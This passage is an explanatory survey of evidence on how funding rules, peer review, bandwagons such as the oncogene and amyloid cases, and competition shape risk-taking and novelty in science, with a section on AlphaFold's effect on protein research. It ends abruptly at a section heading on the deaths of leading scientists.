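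Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied about 550,000 proteins from many species. Scientists had determined the shapes of roughly 8% of them before AlphaFold's release, so AlphaFold revealed far more about the rest. Research on both groups had been growing at similar rates until then. After the release, excluding papers that merely report a shape, research on the previously unsolved proteins grew by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. Missing shapes had evidently held some research back. But the solved proteins had started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, and a 40% relative rise narrows that gap only to between 6 and 13 times.

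Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used the model from Stoeger and colleagues to identify 6,981 of 15,056 human genes as potentially understudied. Among papers that draw on protein structures, the share concerning these genes fell until 2021 and then levelled off. Sun and colleagues estimate that it ended up 3.24 percentage points above the earlier trend, a gain equal to 29% of the 2020 share. This implies that nearly half of the genes accounted for only about 11% of these papers in 2020. The researchers can't rule out that laboratories reopening after the pandemic contributed to the change.

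Studies disagree on whether AlphaFold led scientists to determine the shapes of more unfamiliar proteins by experiment. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins whose shapes AlphaFold could predict confidently with those it could not. Confident predictions for a whole protein raised the rate of new experimental structures by 64% if the protein had already been solved, but did not raise it if the protein was unsolved. For proteins from previously unsolved families, the rate fell by 49%. Sun and colleagues instead followed the whole field over time and found that a long decline in the share of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release, mainly where predictions were confident. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) also found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted more novel structures, though these researchers may have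 been more adventurous to begin with.

Mohnen and Gans's comparison seems to be better evidence of AlphaFold's own effect on these experiments, because it follows the same proteins before and after the release and does not depend on who chose to use the tool. Their result is compatible with the growth in other research that Hill and Stein found, because a biologist with a good prediction of an unfamiliar protein's shape may study the protein without needing to determine its shape by experiment.

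Hill and Stein found no similar shift towards the previously unsolved proteins in early tests of potential drugs up to 2024, although the estimates are imprecise. They suspect that knowing a protein's shape is of little use to drug developers until biologists know what the protein does in a disease. Research on the role of these proteins in disease was growing quickly by 2024.

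## Grant funding: how reviewers and funding terms affect risk-taking

Many scholars attribute cautious research to the reward system. Grant decisions show those rewards more directly than counts of published links and studied genes, which show what scientists chose but not what they gained or lost by it. The standard NIH grant for an academic laboratory is the R01. A panel of scientists scores each proposal, and NIH's institutes fund proposals largely in order of score until the money runs out. When a grant ends, its holder can compete to renew it. Losing that competition can force a scientist to lay off staff or close the laboratory, and many scientists pay their own salaries from their grants.

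### Risk and renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 cycles of these grants between 1980 and 2015, about 45% of which led to a renewal. They judged how risky each grant was by applying four measures to the papers it produced. The first two are the spread of the papers' citation ranks and the disruption index of the most disruptive paper. The third, "pivoting", is the share of subject-heading pairs in the papers that the investigator had not used in the previous five years. The fourth, "standing out", is the share of pairs that appear in no other funded proposal from the same panel, institute and year. A diabetes researcher who takes up brain imaging may score high on pivoting but low on standing out if the panel funds plenty of imaging.

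On all four measures, NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, from the February 2025 version of the study.

| Measure of risk | Safest tenth, against the middle | Riskiest tenth, against the middle | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
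| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

Each gap comes more from the success of very safe grants than from the failure of very risky ones. A scientist who moves from an ordinary project to a very bold one loses 1.3 to 4.4 points, a fairly modest deterrent. The gain from moving to a very safe project instead is larger, especially on the disruption measure. The most disruptive grants even did better than the next most disruptive ones.

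By contrast, grants whose papers were novel, in that they used recently introduced combinations of subject headings, had higher renewal rates. This advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that funders may favour "safe" forms of novelty, which look innovative but are unlikely to fail. An example would be a laboratory applying a popular new technique to a familiar disease. Someone who measured risk by novelty would have concluded that NIH panels encourage bold research.

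The study is observational, so it does not prove that anyone lost a grant because they took risks. Disorganised scientists, for example, might produce erratic work and also write poor renewal applications. Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the investigator's age, gender, citations and previous funding, as well as the institution, the panel and the year. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least as much as the measured ones to explain the findings away. A harder problem is that they infer risk from outcomes. A grant with a wide spread of outcomes has at least one relatively neglected paper, and a panel might mark the scientist down because it noticed weak work, however risky the research was at the start.

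But the sample leaves out scientists whose risky proposals never won a first grant, and those who never submitted any. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore expect the full penalty to be larger. They cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them.

NIH has special awards for high-risk research, but in 2021 these made up only 1.4% of comparable awards. Since January 2025, after the study period, NIH has also changed its grant policies, its award processes and the number of grants it makes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025).

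### Whether the penalty is too large

Some penalty for risk may be sensible, but Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two kinds of evidence that panels go too far.

They first look at cases where a panel has little information. They argue that a funder should be more willing to take a risk on a newcomer or a new field because it has more to learn from the result. It can keep funding a project that goes well, and loses one grant if the project fails. But the penalty was generally larger for new investigators and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. It was also larger for more novel research when they measured risk by pivoting or standing out, but not clearly larger on the other two measures. Accordingly, they write in the abstract of a later version that the penalty "tends to be" sharper for novel research.

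This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a panel could have good reason to treat newcomers and academy members differently. A newcomer's erratic results may reflect inexperience, while an academy member's are more likely to reflect ambition.

Their other evidence comes from grants that won renewal. If panels hold risky proposals to a higher standard, the risky ones they approve should be better on average than the safer ones. Patents did cite papers from the riskier renewed grants more often. This pattern held for all four measures, but it reversed for the spread of outcomes after the researchers adjusted for the grant's earlier productivity.

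Average results across funded grants are a weak guide to the value of proposals that only just missed funding. Suppose ten risky grants win renewal, and one leads to 100 patents while the rest lead to none, for an average of 10. Ten safe grants lead to five patents each. The risky group has the higher average, but if the panel could recognise the one outstanding proposal in advance, it would gain nothing by funding additional risky proposals like the other nine.

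Panels may also have good reason to be wary of scientists who change topic. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Ryan Hill, Carolyn Stein and their colleagues described a "pivot penalty" across millions of papers and patents. The further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work tended to have. The penalty also appeared when outside events such as COVID-19 prompted the move, so it does not seem to arise only because struggling researchers are more likely to change topic. Azoulay and Greenblatt likewise found that scientists who pivoted in one grant cycle published fewer papers in the next.

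The pivot penalty gives scientists a reason to be conservative, because their knowledge, equipment and contacts are worth less in a new field. It does not show that too many of them change topic, because a newcomer's early papers may do poorly while later ones repay the effort, and citations may partly measure how well a field knows the author. The pivot penalty does make the NIH results look less like prejudice. But when a panel had approved a proposal to change direction and the scientist then did so, the penalty at renewal was about the same. This is some evidence of prejudice, since a panel that thought the move worthwhile might have been expected to allow more time for it to pay off.

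NIH could settle some of these questions with its own records. Paula Stephan and Chiara Franzoni note in a Brookings essay (2023) that outside researchers cannot see rejected proposals, which makes it hard to test how risk-averse the agency is. In another Brookings essay (2023), Azoulay recommends that NIH use its application data to look for the penalty at the first round of funding, and test peer review reforms in randomised trials.

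### How reviewers judge unfamiliar ideas

Experiments can separate a reviewer's habits from the quality of the proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, worked with a US medical school that was offering prizes and seed grants for research on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 of its researchers, from inside and outside the field, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, for 2,130 evaluations in all. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or what other evaluators thought.

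Because the assignment was random, Boudreau and colleagues could measure the effect of expertise on scores. They judged how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing its subject headings with those of the evaluator's own papers. Moving from the closest evaluator to the most distant raised the score by about 0.9 points, a noticeable difference given the standard deviation of 2.6. The researchers think experts are harsher because they see more of a proposal's flaws. They found no sign that evaluators were marking down rivals, such as a sudden drop in scores for the very closest proposals.

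More novel proposals also received lower scores. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's subject-heading pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. After adjusting for the proposal's topic, format and author, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Scores rose with novelty at low levels, and the decline came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

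This finding is much less secure than the one about expertise, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The estimate uses 689 scores, but with about 14 evaluators per proposal, these cover only around 50 proposals. Without the adjustments, the difference was 0.25 points and could easily have been due to chance. A result that depends so heavily on adjustments needs support from a larger study. The adjustments may still be right, because stronger applicants might also propose more novel work, which would hide a novelty penalty in the raw scores. Boudreau and colleagues also can't rule out that very novel projects have lower expected impact, in which case the evaluators were right to score them lower.

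The result does not necessarily conflict with the NIH data, because the two studies measured novelty differently. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted recent combinations of subject headings, while Boudreau and colleagues counted combinations with no precedent. Reviewers may like new ideas that have already gained some acceptance and distrust those that have not. The studies also looked at different stages of funding, and a renewal panel can see what a novel project has produced.

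Reviewers may dislike risk even when an idea is not especially novel. In an experiment in *Peer review* (2022), scientists read mock comments from other reviewers, and the risks described in those comments predicted the scientists' scores more strongly than the strengths did. The researchers acknowledge in their summary for the Peer Review Congress that the experiment involved no grant proposals. Reviewers who read a full proposal may give its risks less weight than these scientists did.

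### What an average score leaves out

The way a funder combines scores can make it more cautious than its reviewers. NIH ranks proposals mainly by their average score. When money is tight, this can work against proposals that divide reviewers, even though a simple average ignores disagreement. Suppose that scores run from 1 to 9, with 9 the best, and a proposal needs an average of 8 to be funded. A proposal that gets an 8 from each of three reviewers is funded. One that gets two 9s and a 4 averages 7.3 and fails, because the scale doesn't let the two enthusiasts score it high enough to offset the sceptic.

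Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists would rank proposals the same way. They asked 313 biomedical scientists who had won NIH grants to rank the projects in each of four sets of four by how much they deserved funding. The titles and abstracts came from real grants, but the researchers made up each project's 30 review scores so they could vary the average and the amount of disagreement separately.

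The average reviewer score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation increased the chance that a scientist chose a project by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. The scientists also preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about. Raising the variance of the scores by one standard deviation added 1.8 percentage points. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance.

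For example, a project with scores of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 has an average of 6 and a variance of 4. At that rate, the scientists would like it about as much as a project that every reviewer scored at 6.4. In one comparison from the study, two projects averaged 6.3, and an NIH-style ranking would put both near the middle. Ranking by the scientists' preferences moved the more disputed project up to the 63rd percentile and the less disputed one down to the 44th.

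Scientists were more tolerant of disagreement about a project when it was close to their own research. Those with the closest expertise gave variance in the scores about 16% as much weight as the average score, compared with 10% for a typical participant and almost none for those furthest away. The difference appeared among participants who reported always opening the abstracts, but not among those who rarely or never did. Even if specialists find more faults in a proposal, they may still see disagreement among colleagues as a reason to fund it.

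A second experiment, with 250 other scientists, tested how budget changes affect choices. Participants chose four projects out of ten, then had to drop one because of a budget cut. The dropped project tended to have a lower average score and more disagreement among reviewers than those they kept. When participants could instead add a fifth project, they showed no preference for one that reviewers disagreed about. If real funders behave the same way, cutting budgets would make them more cautious, but restoring the money would not necessarily make them bolder.

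Carson and colleagues estimate that taking disagreement into account would change about 5% of funding decisions if funders used the preferences of all the scientists, and about 10% if they used those of the relative experts. Even these small shares involve a lot of money. But the experiment shows only what scientists prefer when nothing is at stake, and just 9.2% of the people contacted across the two experiments took part. It also doesn't show that disputed projects turn out better. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, which casts doubt on the idea that disagreement identifies radical research. Disagreement may often be a sign of a badly explained plan. At the time of the 2023 study, Franzoni and Stephan were running a related experiment on funding rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

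### Why rewarding results discourages risk

Caution can arise even if reviewers are unbiased and scores are combined perfectly. Gross and Bergstrom treat the reward system as a contract in which the scientific community can observe a scientist's results but not the effort or risk behind them.

An invented example shows why this causes trouble. Suppose working hard lowers a scientist's utility by 2 units, and the utility of pay is the square root of the amount. If the scientist works hard, a safe project produces an ordinary result nine times in ten, and a risky one produces a major discovery three times in ten. Otherwise, neither produces anything. The table gives the scientist's average utility under four pay schemes, after subtracting the 2 units for any hard work.

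| Payment | No work | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 whatever happens | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 25 for any result, nothing for failure | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 25 for any result, 16 for failure | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 8 for an ordinary result, 75 for a major discovery, nothing for failure | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A scientist on a flat salary does best by doing nothing. Paying only for results solves that problem, but makes the safe project the obvious choice. The community could try to encourage risk by also paying scientists who fail. But because it can't tell an idle scientist from an unlucky one, a payment large enough to encourage risk makes idleness attractive again.

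The last scheme does produce risky research. It costs the same on average as paying 25 for each ordinary result, and it benefits science if a major discovery is worth more than three ordinary ones. But the scientist's average utility falls from 2.5 to 0.6, because the work earns nothing seven times in ten. The community could avoid this loss by keeping the ordinary reward at 25 and raising the prize for a major discovery to 225, but its average spending would triple.

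Scientists largely run their own reward system through peer review and promotion, so Gross and Bergstrom expect them to settle for one that protects their livelihoods at some cost to progress. By their account, this can happen even if reviewers are not timid, and telling reviewers to be bolder would not remove the conflict between scientists' livelihoods and progress. Unlike in the break-even calculation for chemists, the project that scientists avoid here may be the better choice on average.

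A funder could more easily tolerate failure without paying for idleness if it could see how hard scientists worked, or could choose people who would work hard without the threat of losing their income.

### A funder that tolerates failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, selects accomplished biomedical scientists and funds them rather than particular projects. In the 1990s its appointments lasted five years and were renewable, and investigators were free to drop an idea that was not working. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and more closely defined goals, and a scientist whose project failed could easily lose the renewal.

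In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) followed 73 scientists, appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. Because the institute selects outstanding scientists, the researchers compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, rather than with ordinary NIH grant holders. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records most resembled those of the appointees, then compared how the two groups' work changed over time.

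They estimate that the appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointees also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. Their papers' subject keywords were newer and differed more from those of their earlier work, which suggests that they were exploring new topics. Azoulay told MIT News that for this to happen, a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

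The rise in flops matters to the argument because flops should have fallen if the funder had merely picked the best scientists. But flops rose no faster than total output, so an average paper was about as likely to flop as before, while its chance of reaching the top 1% rose by roughly 40%. That isn't quite what one would expect if the scientists had simply started taking more risks. It could also reflect better-funded laboratories, or talent that the institute's selectors noticed but the matching didn't capture. Prizewinners with similar publication records may have differed in the promise of their unpublished ideas, which a good selector looks for.

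The comparison also can't show which of the institute's terms mattered, because its investigators received generous funding and prestige as well as time and freedom. The blog Nintil calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and expresses doubt that a scheme built around a narrow elite would work as well for everyone else. Gross and Bergstrom's model gives some reason to share that doubt, since a funder that knows less about its scientists can't be as sure that those who fail have worked hard.

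Many funders believe that longer support encourages risk-taking, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave this as a reason for extending its appointments to seven years. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Tham and Myers (2023) tested the idea by asking academics how hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes would change their research. Tenured professors said longer grants would make them somewhat more willing to take risks, but those without tenure did not, perhaps because they could still lose their jobs when the grant ends.

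## Bandwagons in cancer and Alzheimer's research

Herding usually depends on scientists watching one another, whereas grant rules can make scientists cautious even if they never look at what their colleagues are doing. Herding can happen even when everyone reasons well and nobody gains by conforming, so a crowded field doesn't prove that its scientists are timid or lazy. Cancer and Alzheimer's research have both had large bandwagons, with rather different results.

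### How sensible people can herd

The best-known explanation of bandwagons is in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992). In their model, people face the same decision one after another. Each has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. An informational cascade starts when the earlier choices outweigh any one person's evidence, so everyone from then on sensibly ignores their own.

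Suppose scientists must choose between topics A and B. A is better, but nobody has any reason at first to favour either. Each scientist runs a small pilot experiment that points to the better topic 70% of the time. The first scientist follows the pilot. The second can work out from that choice what the first pilot showed. If the second pilot agrees, the second scientist makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied and the second scientist tosses a coin.

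Suppose the first two scientists both chose B. Even if the third scientist's pilot favours A, it only cancels out the first pilot, and the second scientist's choice is still weak evidence for B. The third scientist therefore chooses B whatever the pilot shows, so the fourth learns nothing new from that choice. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also chooses B, as does every scientist after that.

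The first two scientists both choose A with probability 59.5% and both choose B with probability 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, their evidence cancels out, and the next two choose as if they were the first. The field therefore ends up on B, the wrong topic, with probability 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. About 96% of fields are locked into a topic after four scientists have chosen.

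| How the field chooses | Chance of the wrong topic |
|---|---|
| One scientist decides alone | 30% |
| In sequence, tossing a coin when the evidence is tied | 25% |
| In sequence, following one's own pilot when the evidence is tied | 16% |
| Majority vote of 15 scientists who judge independently | 5% |

A thousand scientists who choose in sequence and toss coins are only slightly more reliable than one scientist alone, even though together they have more than enough evidence to find the right answer.

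The model assumes that the pilots are independent and equally accurate, that everyone knows this, and that a topic's value doesn't depend on how many people choose it. Real science departs from these assumptions. Scientists can also see each other's published evidence as well as each other's choices, and in the model a field that shared its pilots would eventually settle on the better topic. But scientists leave many failures unpublished, which brings them closer to the model. Latecomers to a crowded topic may also find less left to discover, which should discourage herding.

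A respected leader can make matters worse. If the first scientist's pilot is known to be 71% accurate and everyone else's 70%, everyone copies the first, and the field is wrong 29% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect the success of a scientific theory to depend on the reputation of its early supporters, since even physicists can't check the evidence for every major theory. (Eminent scientists may also act as gatekeepers, which is a different kind of influence.)

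Because a cascade rests on little evidence, a little public evidence can end it. When pilot studies are 75% accurate, a field has an 81% chance of ending up on the right topic. An average of one public result per thousand scientists raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. Cascades also produce fads because they are so fragile. In one of the paper's examples, the better option has a 5% chance of changing, but the crowd has a more than 9% chance of switching.

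Some farmers in New Mexico may have gone through such a reversal. None of the 84 growers in one village planted a new hybrid corn in 1945, 60% did by 1947, and only 3% did in 1949. The corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, but the villagers decided it tasted worse.

Conformity that comes from jobs, money or punishment is different because it usually becomes harder to break as more people join. This is another reason to follow Lowery and colleagues' suggestion and look at how a field responds to bad news.

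### From viruses to oncogenes

In cancer research, one fashion collapsed shortly before another took off. The sociologist Joan Fujimura describes both in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), drawing on documents, interviews and her own observations in laboratories.

The first fashion was for viruses. In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute started a programme on the premise that viruses cause many human cancers, and eventually spent almost $1 billion on it. Virologists found viral genes that caused tumours in laboratory animals, but could not link those genes to tumours that arise naturally. In 1974 a review committee wrote an extremely critical report, and in 1980 the institute broke up the programme. This fashion took far longer to end than the one for hybrid corn, perhaps because a farmer can taste a new crop after one harvest, while researchers can go on promising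 results for years.

The virologists needed something new, and oncogenes were a good candidate. Oncogenes are altered versions of genes found in normal cells, and they can make a cell cancerous. Virologists and molecular biologists had arrived at them through separate lines of research, and they argued that oncogenes could explain cancers that other researchers attributed to chemicals, radiation, hormones or viruses.

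Fujimura argues that the oncogene theory started a bandwagon only because it came in a package with recombinant DNA technology, the methods for cutting, joining and copying genes. In the 1970s these methods required rare skills. By the early 1980s a laboratory could buy a manual of recipes, order the enzymes by post and use a machine to make short pieces of DNA. Even before the machines arrived, one student with no sequencing experience worked out about 1,000 letters of DNA in seven months. One oncogene laboratory received so many requests for its genetic probes that a technician spent all day sending them out, until the laboratory handed its stocks to a non-profit supplier.

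With the package, newcomers also knew what to do next. A researcher described the steps to Fujimura in 1983: identify a protein involved in turning cells cancerous, then clone and sequence its gene. Projects like this were quick and easy to explain to a funder. Most oncogene researchers published between two and 15 papers a year.

NIH funding for oncogene research grew from $5.5 million for 54 projects in 1983 to $103.2 million for 648 projects in 1987. Some of this growth may be only relabelling, because NIH had no oncogene category before 1983 and applicants had a reason to use a fashionable word. But NIH support for the broader category of genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987.

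In Fujimura's account, researchers were joining the bandwagon by 1984 mainly because it was a bandwagon. A graduate student in immunology switched to studying an oncogene after a professor pointed out where the funding was. A senior scientist complained that young researchers who need quick data for a grant application avoid fundamental problems and add a little to a "well-plowed field".

The early oncogene researchers changed the topic itself by producing tools, training students and creating jobs, so a newcomer in 1984 could get more done than one in 1978. The bandwagon therefore wasn't an informational cascade, in which early choosers influence only what later ones believe. Following the early researchers was sensible even for someone who had no view on whether the theory was right. The danger is that the same advantages could build up around a mediocre topic that happened to get its tools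 first.

Oncogenes turned out to be a worthwhile research topic. Two of the virologists who traced them to normal cells, Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, won the 1989 Nobel Prize in medicine. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab and imatinib, which made one form of leukaemia manageable, both act on the products of oncogenes. But the research did not lead to the common cure for cancer that some enthusiasts had hoped for.

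It is harder to say what the bandwagon displaced. By 1983, the National Cancer Institute had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years. Its director said that year that other work must give way to oncogenes, though he defended the cut on scientific grounds. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a large cancer centre in New York, shifted its emphasis from immunology to molecular biology. Drugs that help the immune system attack tumours have since become a major cancer treatment. Nobody knows whether they would have come sooner if more immunologists had stayed in their field, but the example shows that a bandwagon can form around a worthwhile topic and still draw too many people from others.

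The virus programme also looks better in hindsight than it did in 1980. Its research on viral genes led to the discovery of oncogenes, and viruses do cause some human cancers, including most cervical cancers, though the programme's supporters exaggerated their role.

### The amyloid hypothesis

People with Alzheimer's disease have deposits of a protein called amyloid beta in their brains, which start to form before symptoms appear. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up triggers the disease, so removing the protein or reducing its production should slow the decline.

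Drug companies had good reasons to believe this. Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, points to mutations, discovered about three decades ago, that cause rare inherited forms of the disease and implicate amyloid. The protein was also an attractive drug target, and brain scans later let researchers measure it in living patients. As with oncogenes, researchers had both a plausible theory and convenient tools for pursuing it. But Yassine, who runs an Alzheimer's laboratory, finds it striking that so much of the industry converged on one strategy. He asks whether companies moved too quickly from the inherited disease to the much more common form that begins late in life.

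Researchers persisted in testing anti-amyloid drugs for Alzheimer's. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) counts 17 placebo-controlled trials of seven anti-amyloid antibodies between 2014 and 2024, with 20,342 participants. Twelve of the trials tested drugs that missed their main goals. Three more tested aducanumab, which failed one of its two pivotal trials and later left the market. Only two tested drugs that doctors now use, lecanemab and donanemab.

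Critics say that the field also shut out alternatives. In 2019 Sharon Begley reported in STAT, a health news outlet, on interviews with more than two dozen scientists who had pursued other explanations. They described having papers rejected, losing grants and not being invited to speak. These accounts deserve some weight because there are many, but they can't show how good the rejected work was. Reviewers may give much the same reasons for rejecting a weak proposal as for rejecting one that threatens a theory they favour.

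Critics also point to a widely cited amyloid paper that was retracted for doctored images, a case mentioned in IFLScience's *Alzheimer's drugs that target amyloid plaques have no meaningful effects*. The paper may have misled some laboratories, but the genetic evidence for amyloid does not depend on it.

#### What the antibody trials found

The most damaging recent assessment is Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* (2026), a review of 17 trials. It concludes that the antibodies make little or no difference to memory and thinking after 18 months, and recommends that future research concentrate on other treatments. The antibodies also cause brain swelling, which scans found in 119 of every 1,000 people who took them and 12 of every 1,000 who took a placebo.

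The average effect on memory and thinking was 0.11 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical treated patient did better than about 54% of the placebo group, compared with 50% if the drugs did nothing.

Defenders object that averaging results across the drugs is misleading. If two drugs out of ten each slow decline by 10 points and the other eight do nothing, the average is 2 points, though no drug had that effect. Bart De Strooper, a dementia researcher at University College London, said that combining failed and successful drugs "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". His colleague John Hardy added that the antibodies work differently, with aducanumab removing existing deposits and lecanemab mainly binding to soluble forms of amyloid. Alzheimer's Society's *New Cochrane review of amyloid targeting Alzheimer's disease treatments* also argues against abandoning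 research on amyloid.

The objection is right about the average, but the effect is still small without it. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at the same university, told reporters that even in individual trials the benefits were generally around 2% of the tests' range. The US Alzheimer's Association replies, in HealthDay's *New Alzheimer's drugs provide no meaningful benefit, major evidence review concludes*, that its registry of patients in ordinary clinics shows a meaningful slowing similar to that in the trials. But a registry has no placebo group, so it is weak evidence about the size of a small benefit.

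The two sides also disagree about whether the drugs have a lasting benefit. A critic quoted by Pulse Today said that after three years there is no difference between patients who started treatment early and those who started late, which suggests that the drugs ease symptoms without changing the disease. The charity Alzheimer's Research UK points to newer data suggesting a modest but lasting benefit.

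#### Whether researchers should have given up sooner

A few failed trials are not a good reason to abandon a promising hypothesis, because a trial can fail even when the hypothesis is right. Suppose researchers are initially 80% sure that removing amyloid helps patients noticeably. Suppose also that a trial fails 60% of the time if they are right, perhaps because the dose is too low, and 97.5% of the time if they are wrong. One failure should then lower their confidence to 71%, five failures to 26%, and twelve to about 1%.

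But if they then count lecanemab and donanemab as two successes, their confidence should rise back to 75%. If they think the benefits are too small for patients to notice, the drugs count as two more failures. Much of the argument therefore depends on how large a benefit must be to count as a success.

The calculation also treats the failures as independent. It may still be that every trial treated patients too late in the disease, in which case twelve failures provide little more evidence than one. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) described a trial of donanemab in people without symptoms, which was under way in September. A clear failure there would remove one of the best remaining reasons to discount the earlier results.

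Other news from late 2026 has favoured the critics. Walters (2026), in *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial*, reported that sabirnetug, an antibody aimed at soluble clumps of amyloid, lowered amyloid but missed its main goal in a mid-stage trial, and that its developer stopped work on it. The result counts against the hope that attacking a different form of amyloid would be enough.

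Meanwhile diranersen, which targets a different protein called tau, produced encouraging interim results. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that patients on one dose declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those who had started on a placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on an 18-point scale, or about 6%. That looks better than the antibodies' 2%, but the tests and patients differ, and a larger trial could easily shrink the difference. It is also unclear why higher doses did no better, as *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs* (Bell, 2026) noted in July.

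Diranersen, which reduces the production of tau, is a type of drug that only recently became practical for brain diseases, so nobody could have run this trial when the amyloid programmes began. Even if the tau result holds up, it would not by itself show that companies wasted decades on amyloid.

The early rush to amyloid looks justified, because the genetic evidence was strong and did not depend on how many people were already studying the protein. Researchers' long persistence with it is harder to defend. Heavy investment in drugs and careers, along with a sincere belief that the next antibody would be better, is a more likely cause than an informational cascade, which a series of public failures should have broken. The trial record cannot show how much the investment and the belief each contributed.

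### What crowding does to the quality of research

A crowd can also change how carefully scientists work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model scientists deciding how long to spend on a project. More time improves the work but increases the risk that a rival publishes first. In the model, the most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists have the most reason to rush them.

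Hill and Stein tested this in structural biology, where researchers determine the shapes of proteins. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, provides objective measures of each structure's quality. The structures with the highest potential did attract more competition, and scientists completed them faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. This supports competition as the cause, because if promising proteins were simply harder to study, those scientists should have struggled just as much. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures produced since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. But rushing also lets other biologists benefit from a structure sooner.

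Losing a race to publish a protein structure reduces a team's rewards but doesn't eliminate them. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that losing teams received 21% fewer citations than winners and were less likely to publish in a top journal. This helps explain why scientists keep entering races. Suppose the winner of a two-team race gets 100 citations and the loser gets 79. A team with an even chance of winning expects 89.5, so if it cares only about citations, it will prefer the race to an uncontested protein worth 85. Both teams then work on the same structure when they could have solved two different ones.

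A second study of the same claim is useful if it serves as a check on the first. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, found that how good a check it is depends on who does it. They compared 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a gene with a large set of robot-run experiments on human cells. Guessing the direction would be right about half the time. Among effects that held across experimental conditions, claims with low support, typically from a single paper, matched the experimental results 60% of the time, 19% more often than expected by chance. The best-supported claims, with an average of about seven confirming papers each, matched 45.5% more often than expected by chance.

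Claims with more papers therefore tended to be more reliable, which is an argument for having many scientists work on the same problem. But among 2,493 claims supported by several papers, the odds of replication were 6.3 times higher for claims whose papers shared the fewest authors than for those whose papers shared the most. If the least independent claims had an even chance of replicating, the most independent would have about an 86% chance. Claims whose papers used different methods were also more likely to replicate. Papers with an author in common agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams, so some of the agreement within a close community probably reflects shared habits or a reluctance to publish contrary results.

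Much the same problem arises in the cascade model, where 15 independent judgements are far more informative than a thousand that follow the first few. But the study is observational, and solid claims may attract outside teams more easily than shaky ones. The robots' results are also an imperfect standard, because a drug can affect cells differently in another tissue or at another dose.

Danchev and colleagues also found some evidence that scientists are right to follow one another. For claims that eventually gained strong support, the first paper matched the robots' results 72% of the time, compared with 60% for claims that nobody followed up. Scientists may have recognised the more promising findings before many others were working on them. But part of the difference comes from the study's definition of strong support, which required later papers to agree with the claim.

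## Leading scientists' deaths, ageing and the slow turnover of ideas

Critics of the amyloid hypothesis say that established researchers shut them out, but their accounts cannot show how a field would develop without its leaders. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are persuaded. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea by following small areas of biomedicine after a leading scientist died.

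### What happened after a star died

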